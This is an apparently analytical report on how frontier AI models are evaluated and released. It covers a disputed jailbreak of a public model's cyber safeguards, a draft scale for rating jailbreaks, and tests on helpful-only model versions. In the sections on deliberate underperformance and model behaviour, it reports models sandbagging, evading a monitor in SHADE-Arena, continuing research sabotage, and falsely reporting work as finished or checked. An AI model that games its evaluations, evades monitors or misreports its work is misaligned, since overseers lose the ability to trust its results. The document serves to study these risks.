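Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sources told Axios that this gave access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One official said other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

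Nolan reports a similar account from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter with the company.

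Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought there had been no real bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine, although Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

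The officials were concerned with the model behind the safeguards, since any gap in them might give access to Mythos-level abilities, while Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what users had actually obtained through the gap. Anthropic and Moussouris have much better evidence on that narrower question, because a small model could do the same.

But the evidence doesn't settle the officials' worry. According to Moussouris, the researchers tested Fable 5 on known vulnerabilities and on ones they planted themselves. If weaker models can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show whether the bypass also gives access to Mythos-level skill. Anthropic could fairly say that the report had exposed no such skill, but showing that the bypass couldn't expose it would have required testing on targets that only Mythos 5 can handle.

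### Four measures of severity

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. Just after the launch, Anthropic had disputed another jailbreak claim, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for scoring jailbreaks on four measures, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

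| Measure | What it covers | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs expert prompting and many retries |
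| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

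By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass produced no capability gain, so the scale would presumably rate it CJS-0. An official who feared what else the bypass might unlock would object that the score depends on which targets the testers happened to try. The scale partly allows for this concern by letting reviewers raise the level when they judge that the score misses a real risk, but they would need a reason to suspect more than the test had shown.

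The scale also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output would be rated CJS-0 today.

How long a safety conclusion about the public version holds depends partly on what other models are available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, now roughly matches Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. A complete break of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore give an attacker less of an advantage than it would have in June, even if the safeguards hadn't changed. This applies less to Fable 5.1, whose safeguards restrict a stronger model.

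Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, which is consistent with the several narrow successes in testing.

### The price of a wider safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's threshold so that it blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as well as harmful ones. This safety margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the threshold slightly will unblock only the probably harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

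The safeguards mostly affect legitimate users because there are so many more of them than attackers. Suppose the safeguards flag 40,000 of a million sessions, and 1,000 of the million come from attackers. Even if the safeguards flag every attacker's session, 39,000 of the flagged sessions belong to other people. Some of those people will be security professionals whose work Anthropic means to block for the general public, but many will have asked for something Anthropic would rather allow.

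The classifier that ended the suspension could block the technique only by also blocking some ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and she was at least partly right.

Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards. Mowshowitz had described the range of blocked biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. The change cut biology blocks by about 85%, though dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. But the narrower safety margin leaves less room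 for error, so earlier tests of how well the biology safeguards resisted attack would need repeating.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity policy is also looser about finding vulnerabilities, and it permits much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. A tester who reported the same result in September would have found a permitted use, so the number of jailbreaks can fall between versions without the safeguards becoming harder to defeat.

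## Do results from a helpful-only or pre-release version hold for the version that ships?

Hired testers attacked the released version of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic measured part of the danger its safeguards are meant to contain on an unreleased version. That version was helpful-only, meaning it had no refusal training, and it came from an earlier snapshot than the released model. Results from that version hold for the released model only if neither difference affects them.

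### Why developers test a version that nobody will use

A refusal can hide an ability, so a developer that tested only the finished product on weapons questions would learn little about what someone could get from it after jailbreaking it or stealing its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators learn more if they can query a helpful-only model and switch off the classifiers. They can then estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities and how much protection the classifiers add.

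*FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that a service could drop as many as 78.6% of requests without returning either an answer or a refusal. An evaluator who counted these as refusals would mistake the effect of a filter for the effect of the model's training.

Anthropic also starts testing before training ends. Its human trials need specialists to take part and others to grade the results, so waiting for the final weights would mean delaying the launch or skipping the trials. The company tests several snapshots and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend during training.

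*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a way to avoid the gap between snapshots. To test for malicious use, the open model's developers apply abliteration, the edit that suppresses refusals, to each release candidate and test the edited and unedited copies side by side. This works only if the edit succeeds, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that abliteration did not reduce Qwen3's refusals.

### Which version Anthropic used for which test

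For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only version for expert red-teaming, the uplift trials and the automated tests about known biological weapons. It ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final model because the model has little reason to refuse those tasks. In one, for example, the model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Anthropic also used the final model for the plant-disease exercise. In a footnote, Anthropic says that it did not directly compare the two versions but expects their risk-relevant capabilities "to have been broadly similar".

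For known weapons, it matters little whether the helpful-only version was weaker than the final model. Anthropic had already decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to help people make these weapons and to apply the matching protections, so the protections would have been the same either way.

Any difference between the versions matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the danger threshold but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one of the human trials, five teams used the helpful-only version to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. If the final model could have closed some of those gaps, the trial understated the danger.

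The final model might have been stronger, for two reasons. It had more training, which usually adds skill. Training a model to stop refusing can also damage its other abilities, and Anthropic suggested in September that something like this may have happened. Red-teamers who used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 complained of overoptimistic plans, errors of scale, guessed figures and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic had seen some of these faults in other versions, but said they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

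Those faults were also among Anthropic's reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a scarce specialist. Part of the evidence that the model is below the threshold may therefore come from how Anthropic prepared it for testing. The preparation probably doesn't explain all of that evidence, because the final Mythos 5 also produced few new ideas in the plant-disease exercise.

The September card is inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic introduces its risk findings by saying that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second, more detailed account is presumably correct.

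Anthropic could easily check its assumption that the two versions are "broadly similar" by running the automated tests about novel weapons on both, since those tests don't provoke refusals. Similar scores would support the assumption, and a gap would give some idea of how much the human trials had underestimated the final model.

### Checks for deliberate underperformance

Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which had no refusal training, still sometimes considered refusing harmful biology tasks or making little effort on them. This could have lowered its scores, so the company looked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

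For Mythos 5, it sampled 2,440 test transcripts. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version's tests on known biological weapons. The other 740 came from Mythos 5 itself, 500 from cyber tasks and 240 from AI research tasks. Mythos Preview scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the nine with the most worrying scores.

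Eight of the nine transcripts came from the helpful-only version. In six, it considered refusing but made a proper attempt. In the other two, it decided not to try too hard to evade DNA order screening, although Anthropic wasn't sure that this made its answers worse. In the ninth transcript, the model decided not to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its score.

The September check covered 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 from Mythos 5.1's cyber tests. The grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One transcript looked strange, but only because the model's answer had become nonsense.

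Finding no sandbagging in 500 transcripts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on how often the grader would find it in such tests. The true rate could be higher, because a transcript might show no sign that the model deliberately gave a slightly worse answer. AISI's blue team was looking for this kind of behaviour and still couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models.

The June sample also left out the human trials, and Anthropic says none of the tests it reviewed were critical to its decisions about risk. The company argues that an expert working with the model would easily notice any hesitation and get past it. This is plausible for hesitation the model expresses, but an expert who gets a mediocre plan may conclude that the model isn't very good at planning.

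Anthropic also ran a smaller behavioural audit on Mythos 5 and the helpful-only version, with about 1,450 investigations of each. Like Mythos 5, the helpful-only version very rarely took misaligned actions on its own initiative. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It would cooperate with misuse even after saying that an AI shouldn't.

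The audit is fairly good evidence that removing refusals didn't give the model new goals that could distort the other tests. It also suggests that some propensity results transfer between versions with and without refusal training. Misuse results clearly don't transfer, and Anthropic left those measures out because it expected them to get worse. The audit didn't measure skill, so it doesn't show whether the two versions were equally capable.

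### The same model with a different score

Test conditions can change the result even when a developer tests the right version. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the average speedup. While testing Mythos 5, the company found that earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available. It standardized the processor configuration and repeated the test on older models, with about 30 attempts each.

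| Model | Published speedup | Speedup in the re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× | none |

Mythos 5's speedup is 64% higher than the one Anthropic originally published for Mythos Preview, but only 14% higher than Mythos Preview's in the re-run. A reader who compared the new score with the old one would have seen a large jump in a skill that could speed up AI development, but most of that jump came from the change in the test. The re-run also widened Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16% to 65%, so no single factor could have corrected all the published figures.

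This bug probably didn't affect Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5, because the company no longer uses these research tasks to rule out danger now that recent models do so well on them. The re-run also gave Opus 4.8 a surprisingly low average score of 32.64×. Anthropic found that the model usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The average therefore understated what Opus 4.8 could do, even though the model hadn't refused anything or tried to hide its ability.

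Changes to a test can also reverse a ranking. On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test is poor evidence that one version is weaker than another.

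Results also depend on the prompt. SHADE-Arena measures how often a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, the model almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, but an automatically optimised prompt raised its success rate to 9.2%. In September, Anthropic used optimised prompts for every model and reported a rate of 16–17% for Mythos 5.1. Comparing that rate with Mythos 5's near-zero result from June would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

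Pre-release tests can predict behaviour after launch if they resemble real use closely enough. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) took conversations from a previous model's users and had a new model write the next response. The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4, Carroll made the predictions before seeing the outcome. The predictions were useful estimates of how often the model misbehaved after release, and were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult conversations.

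The method needs conversations that resemble those the new model will have. For a public version, a developer could take them from its predecessor's traffic. A version reserved for security specialists would require conversations with people doing similar work.

### Models that changed between the test and the launch

Realistic tests don't help if the developer then releases a different model. In 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to ARC Evals, an outside evaluation team later renamed METR. ARC Evals found them ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

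ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. This kind of mismatch is especially dangerous because the reassuring result came from a weaker version than the one the public received.

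More often, the pre-release version scores higher than the one that ships, because companies like to show off their best results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting, it answered too few puzzles for a reliable score.

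OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computation available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released version on it directly. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

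In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that the score came from an "experimental chat" version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the released version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

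The policy LMArena published the following month allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. Developers can still test unreleased versions anonymously, but they get those results privately. This prevents a repeat of the Maverick problem as long as the version on the leaderboard is the one the public uses.

Google was more open about a similar difference. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, earning a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Google then sold subscribers a faster "variation" that reached only bronze level on the same problems, according to its *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). It gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics, which made this a tiered release.

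In that announcement, Google also reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think produced safer content than Gemini 2.5 Pro but refused more harmless requests. Google used the name "Gemini 2.5 Deep Think" for both the public version and the gold-medal version, so readers couldn't tell whether the safety results applied to the model the mathematicians received. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states that Epoch tested the public version, not the gold-medal one.

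For safety, overestimating the public version's capability, as someone might have done with o3, is less serious than underestimating it. Estimates of its behaviour could err in either direction, because tuning a model for chat could make its behaviour better or worse.

### Linking a result to the model people use

In these cases, outsiders learned of the mismatch because the developer disclosed it or someone tested the released version. Often, outsiders have no way to check. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven services that host models. A silent update is a change that noticeably affects a system's behaviour but that the provider doesn't disclose. It may be a change to the weights, a classifier, the system prompt or the rules for routing requests.

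Abraham and Bucknall scored the nine companies on 29 questions, with a maximum of 37 points. The average was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23, Anthropic got 20, and Meta came last with 8.

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a model name that always refers to the same version | 5 |
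| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match a response from its API to the evaluation of that version | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

Most of the companies publish safety results, but none give outsiders a way to confirm that the results describe the model they are using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can choose a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. The model behind a name can also change. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

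Anthropic is the only company that names the version it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its Opus 4.7 system card that the evaluations used the final snapshot, but some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate danger, but the resulting figure may not describe any model that Anthropic has released.

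These scores measure what companies disclose publicly, so a low score isn't evidence that a company has secretly changed its models. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence, and there is at least one error. The number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing models is four in the text but three in the count beside it. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

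One proposal is for companies to record every change to a system prompt, classifier or routing rule, and to repeat the full evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount. The proposal also cites Replicate, a hosting service that labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who notes the code can later confirm that the service is running exactly the same version.

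A code that identifies only the weights wouldn't be enough to link a safety result to Fable 5, the public product. Fable 5 would have the same code as Mythos 5, and the code wouldn't have changed when Anthropic replaced the cyber classifier in July or loosened the biology safeguards in August. Anthropic would also have to identify the classifiers, fallback model and system prompt in place during the test.

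## Can a less capable version inherit the stronger one's safety conclusions?

An inherited bound, in which a weaker model counts as safe because a stronger one stayed below a danger threshold, lets a developer skip its most demanding tests on the weaker model. Let C(X, d) be the most that model X can do in domain d, and T(d) the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. For a stronger model A and a weaker model B:

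C(B, d) ≤ C(A, d)

C(A, d) < T(d)

Therefore C(B, d) < T(d)

The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. Its conclusion can still hold if the ranking is wrong. If A falls short of the threshold by a margin m, B also stays below it as long as B is better than A by less than m. When m is small, even a small ranking error could put B over the threshold.

### How Anthropic has used the bound

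A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. In May, Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability and concluded that it did not cross the threshold. The case for Opus 4.8, a public model, therefore relied on a comparison with Mythos Preview, which only partners could use.

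Because Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Anthropic model, Anthropic said in June that its conclusion about the model could not rest on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model", as its conclusions about Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had. It had to assess Mythos 5 directly, and relied mainly on its own experience of using the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 and wrongly reported work as finished or checked in 16. In one case, it told an engineer that a software release looked healthy after checking for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated.

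METR, the outside evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not determine an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. It still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The conclusion about Mythos 5 is therefore more a judgement than a measurement, as was the one about Mythos Preview, which rested on the same two grounds. Applying such a conclusion to a weaker model carries over the uncertainty, unless that model is so much weaker that doubts about the stronger one no longer matter.

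The threshold's cost condition complicates the ranking because a weaker model could meet it when a stronger one does not. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five. A model that could do all the research at twenty times the staff's cost would not meet this condition, but a slightly weaker model that could still do the work at twice the staff's cost would.

Weaker versions of a model are usually cheaper. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, so it could not inherit a safety conclusion that depended on Fable 5's price. But Anthropic cleared its models because they lacked the relevant ability, so the stronger model's result still bounds the weaker one's.

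### Ranking models in the relevant domain

It can be hard to tell which of two models is weaker, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's general capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and in September it was 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. The 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap (157.35 to 167.11 for Opus 5 and 156.30 to 165.46 for Mythos 5), so the index doesn't reliably rank the two models. Their scores on individual tests can still differ widely.

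| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 160.73 | 159.46 |
| Building a full Firefox exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench (planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks) | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Speeding up an already optimised training program | 14.19× | 8.36× |
| Passing complex tests for a new compiler | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Completing AISI's simulated attack on a company network | 8 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |

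Suppose a developer had tested only Opus 5 at writing exploits, found it below a danger threshold, and used the index to argue that Mythos 5 must be below it too. Mythos 5 is far better at writing exploits, so the developer could have cleared a dangerous model. Opus 5 was deliberately not trained on cyber tasks, and an average over many benchmarks can easily hide such a gap.

Even cybersecurity is too broad for a single ranking of the two models. In AISI's results, which Anthropic reproduced in its July card, Opus 5 completed the simulated network attack slightly more often than Mythos 5, but the difference could easily be luck. On a better-defended network, Opus 5 got one step further than Mythos 5 on its best attempt but completed fewer steps on average. AISI judged the two similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security. Mythos 5's ability can therefore be treated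 as an upper limit on Opus 5's for writing exploits but not for working through a network, and a dangerous attack may need both skills.

The ranking is also mixed within AI research. Opus 5 did much better at speeding up the already optimised training program but worse on the compiler tests. Anthropic didn't rely on Mythos 5 as a bound in this domain. It considered its experience using Opus 5 and the pace of its research, as it had for Mythos 5.

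### Unequal effort in testing

Developers measure scores, which may understate what a model can do. Let S(X) be model X's score and e(X) the ability that testers failed to bring out, so that C(X) = S(X) + e(X). The ranking C(B) ≤ C(A) then holds only if:

e(B) − e(A) ≤ S(A) − S(B)

A's lead in the scores must be at least as large as the extra ability that testers missed in B. In the invented lock example from earlier, suppose a model becomes dangerous if it can open 45 of the 50 locks. The partner version (A) opens 40 in the test and could open 42 with better prompting. A cheaper model (B) opens 36 because it tends to give up early, but it could open 46. B therefore scores lower than A but is over the threshold.

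Opus 4.8 had this habit on the task of speeding up a small model's training. It averaged a 32.64× speedup, compared with 50.67× for Opus 4.7, although the two models' best attempts were close. Someone who compared only the averages would have thought that Opus 4.8 was well below an upper limit set by Opus 4.7. The best attempts are a better guide to that limit, since a user can tell the model to keep going.

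In one version of ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic has the testing software tell a model to continue when it stops early. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 flags. Giving every model the same instruction makes a ranking more reliable with little effort, although it only corrects low scores caused by stopping early.

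### A narrow margin in biology

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons, but "near the border". In July, it concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in biology and so also below the threshold. This ranking was uncertain, but Anthropic also used it to justify skipping expert red-teaming and human uplift trials for Opus 5.

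Anthropic based that ranking largely on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. The automated tests did not produce the same ranking. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble, and it did slightly better at predicting the properties of unfamiliar RNA sequences.

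Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, it dropped the requirement to ignore the similar protein and then delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the final eight hours.

Opus 5 spent its time building and debugging elaborate checks on its own work. Anthropic sees this as a limit on how far the model could replace a scarce specialist. But it might be a habit that an experienced user could correct. If so, testers missed much of Opus 5's ability, and the ranking could be wrong. Three runs are too few to tell, especially since neither Opus 5 run used the final model. A human trial would have been more informative, but Anthropic had used the ranking to decide it didn't need one.

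Some other evidence supports the ranking. When both models received graded reports from earlier attempts at the RNA task, Mythos 5 did slightly better on all but one measure. Using earlier results to improve a design is closer to real research than a single attempt. Anthropic's ranking is therefore plausible, but it only weakly supports a bound when the stronger model is so near the threshold.

The ranking also affected the safeguards. Opus 5 launched with the same biology protections as Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 also had classifiers that restricted advanced biological research. If the ranking is wrong, the public has a model roughly as capable in biology as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards than Anthropic considered necessary for Fable 5.

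### Behaviour, and models already over the threshold

The bound covers what a model can do but not how it tends to behave. In Anthropic's September audit, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 5, a much less capable model, but slightly more than Opus 5. Ranking the three models by capability would not have predicted those results. A model well below the frontier can also be riskier than the one it replaces. In June, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

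Anthropic therefore added two premises to the claim about capability when it assessed Opus 5's alignment risk. One was that Opus 5's tendencies were no more worrying than Fable 5's. The other was that its ability to act covertly gave no reason to be less confident than with earlier models. In tests, Opus 5 avoided detection better than some recent models, but not as well as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 thus served as the limit for general capability and Mythos Preview as the limit for stealth. Two separate limits are not strictly enough, because a new model could combine the capability of one with the stealth of the other. That model could be dangerous even if the first was safe because it was bad at hiding its actions and the second because it was less capable. For a bound to hold, the stronger model has to match or exceed the weaker one in every ability that the danger requires. The problem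 is probably small here, because Mythos Preview was nearly as capable as Mythos 5.

An inherited conclusion also has to be reviewed when the original one changes. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating. In August, it raised its overall risk assessment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after it learned of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

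If the stronger model is over the threshold, the bound does not show whether the weaker one is too. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, but Opus 5 could be weaker than Mythos 5 and still have that ability. Anthropic had already treated Sonnet 4.6 as having the ability, as a precaution, and it treated Opus 5 the same way because Opus 5 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6. Similarly, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity, so any lower rating for the public GPT-6 Astra needs its own evidence.

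### Two risks that came with public access

A public version can pose risks that the withheld version does not, even if the two are equally capable, partly because the public version is used in many more sessions. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will occur about ten times in a million sessions and 10,000 times in a billion.

Another reason is that different people will use the public version for different things. When Anthropic gave the public access to Mythos 5's underlying model as Fable 5, it assessed the two extra risk pathways that general access creates. It gave three reasons for thinking each risk was low, and rated how much each reason helped.

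| Reason | Undermining research at other AI developers | Undermining decisions in major governments |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tendencies | It probably has no consistent goals that would lead to sabotage (moderate) | The same, although hidden behaviour planted by an adversary is hard to rule out (moderate) |
| Limits on use | The terms of service forbid using it to build rival frontier models, and safeguards discourage this (moderate) | Governments adopt new technology cautiously (moderate) |
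| Monitoring | Operators would probably notice steps towards serious harm (weak) | Users would probably notice them (weak) |

Only the first row relies on tests that could transfer from the withheld model, and those tests are limited. Anthropic checked whether the model's tendencies would change when it worked for another AI developer or a government, but described these checks as "very lightweight". External testers also found that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotaging research if the transcript already showed it doing so. Anthropic discounts this result because the testers had written the first steps of the sabotage. The objection is fair, but the result still matters because research sabotage is the danger in the first pathway.

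Anthropic had already considered both pathways for the public models Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It argued that the differences between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not significantly increase the risk. But because Mythos 5 is the stronger of the two, this argument relies on their similarity. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.8 could provide an upper limit on the risk from a model that was both highly capable and widely available, because Mythos Preview, though nearly as capable as Mythos 5, had no public users, and Opus 4.8 was less capable.

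### What laws and company policies require for variants

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must fully assess the serious risks of each covered model before placing it on the market, but they need not repeat earlier work on that model that is "still appropriate". They must also run lighter tests at suitable points in a model's life. The Code lists user access as one example of what can define these points, so a developer that opens a restricted model to the public might have to test it again.

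The Code also relaxes requirements for "similarly safe or safer models". Developers do not need independent external evaluations of these models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They may also be exempt from publishing summaries of their model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

To use this rule, a developer compares its model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. A model can qualify as a reference if its developer has put it through the Code's full assessment, judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The company making the comparison must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge if the company developed the reference model itself. The company must also have no other reasonable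 grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

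The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty. These conditions are much stricter than the inherited bound because they cover behaviour, safeguards and new routes to harm as well as capability.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no comparable exemption, but it doesn't require particular tests. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prevent them from basing such an assessment on a comparison with a stronger model. They also set their own criteria for a substantial modification, which they must explain in a published safety framework.

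Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model shared only with partners would presumably count as deployed, unless the partners were given access mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

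New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment. It also covered some models made by distillation, or training on a larger model's output, a common way to make a cheaper version of a model. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law close to California's, with similar duties for modified versions and internal use.

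Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis for a model that is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks". Since the comparison is with models it has already analysed, several small improvements can add up to require a new analysis. A model that is no more capable does not require one, even if it behaves very differently and many more people can use it. Anthropic can still publish an analysis voluntarily, and its card for Opus 4.8 covered the two public-access pathways even though that model was less capable than Mythos Preview.

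The comparison models may include some that outsiders can never test. In September, Anthropic mentioned two models from its August Risk Report that it has no plans to release publicly. If either is much more capable than the current public models, a new public model could also be much more capable than earlier public ones without triggering an analysis.

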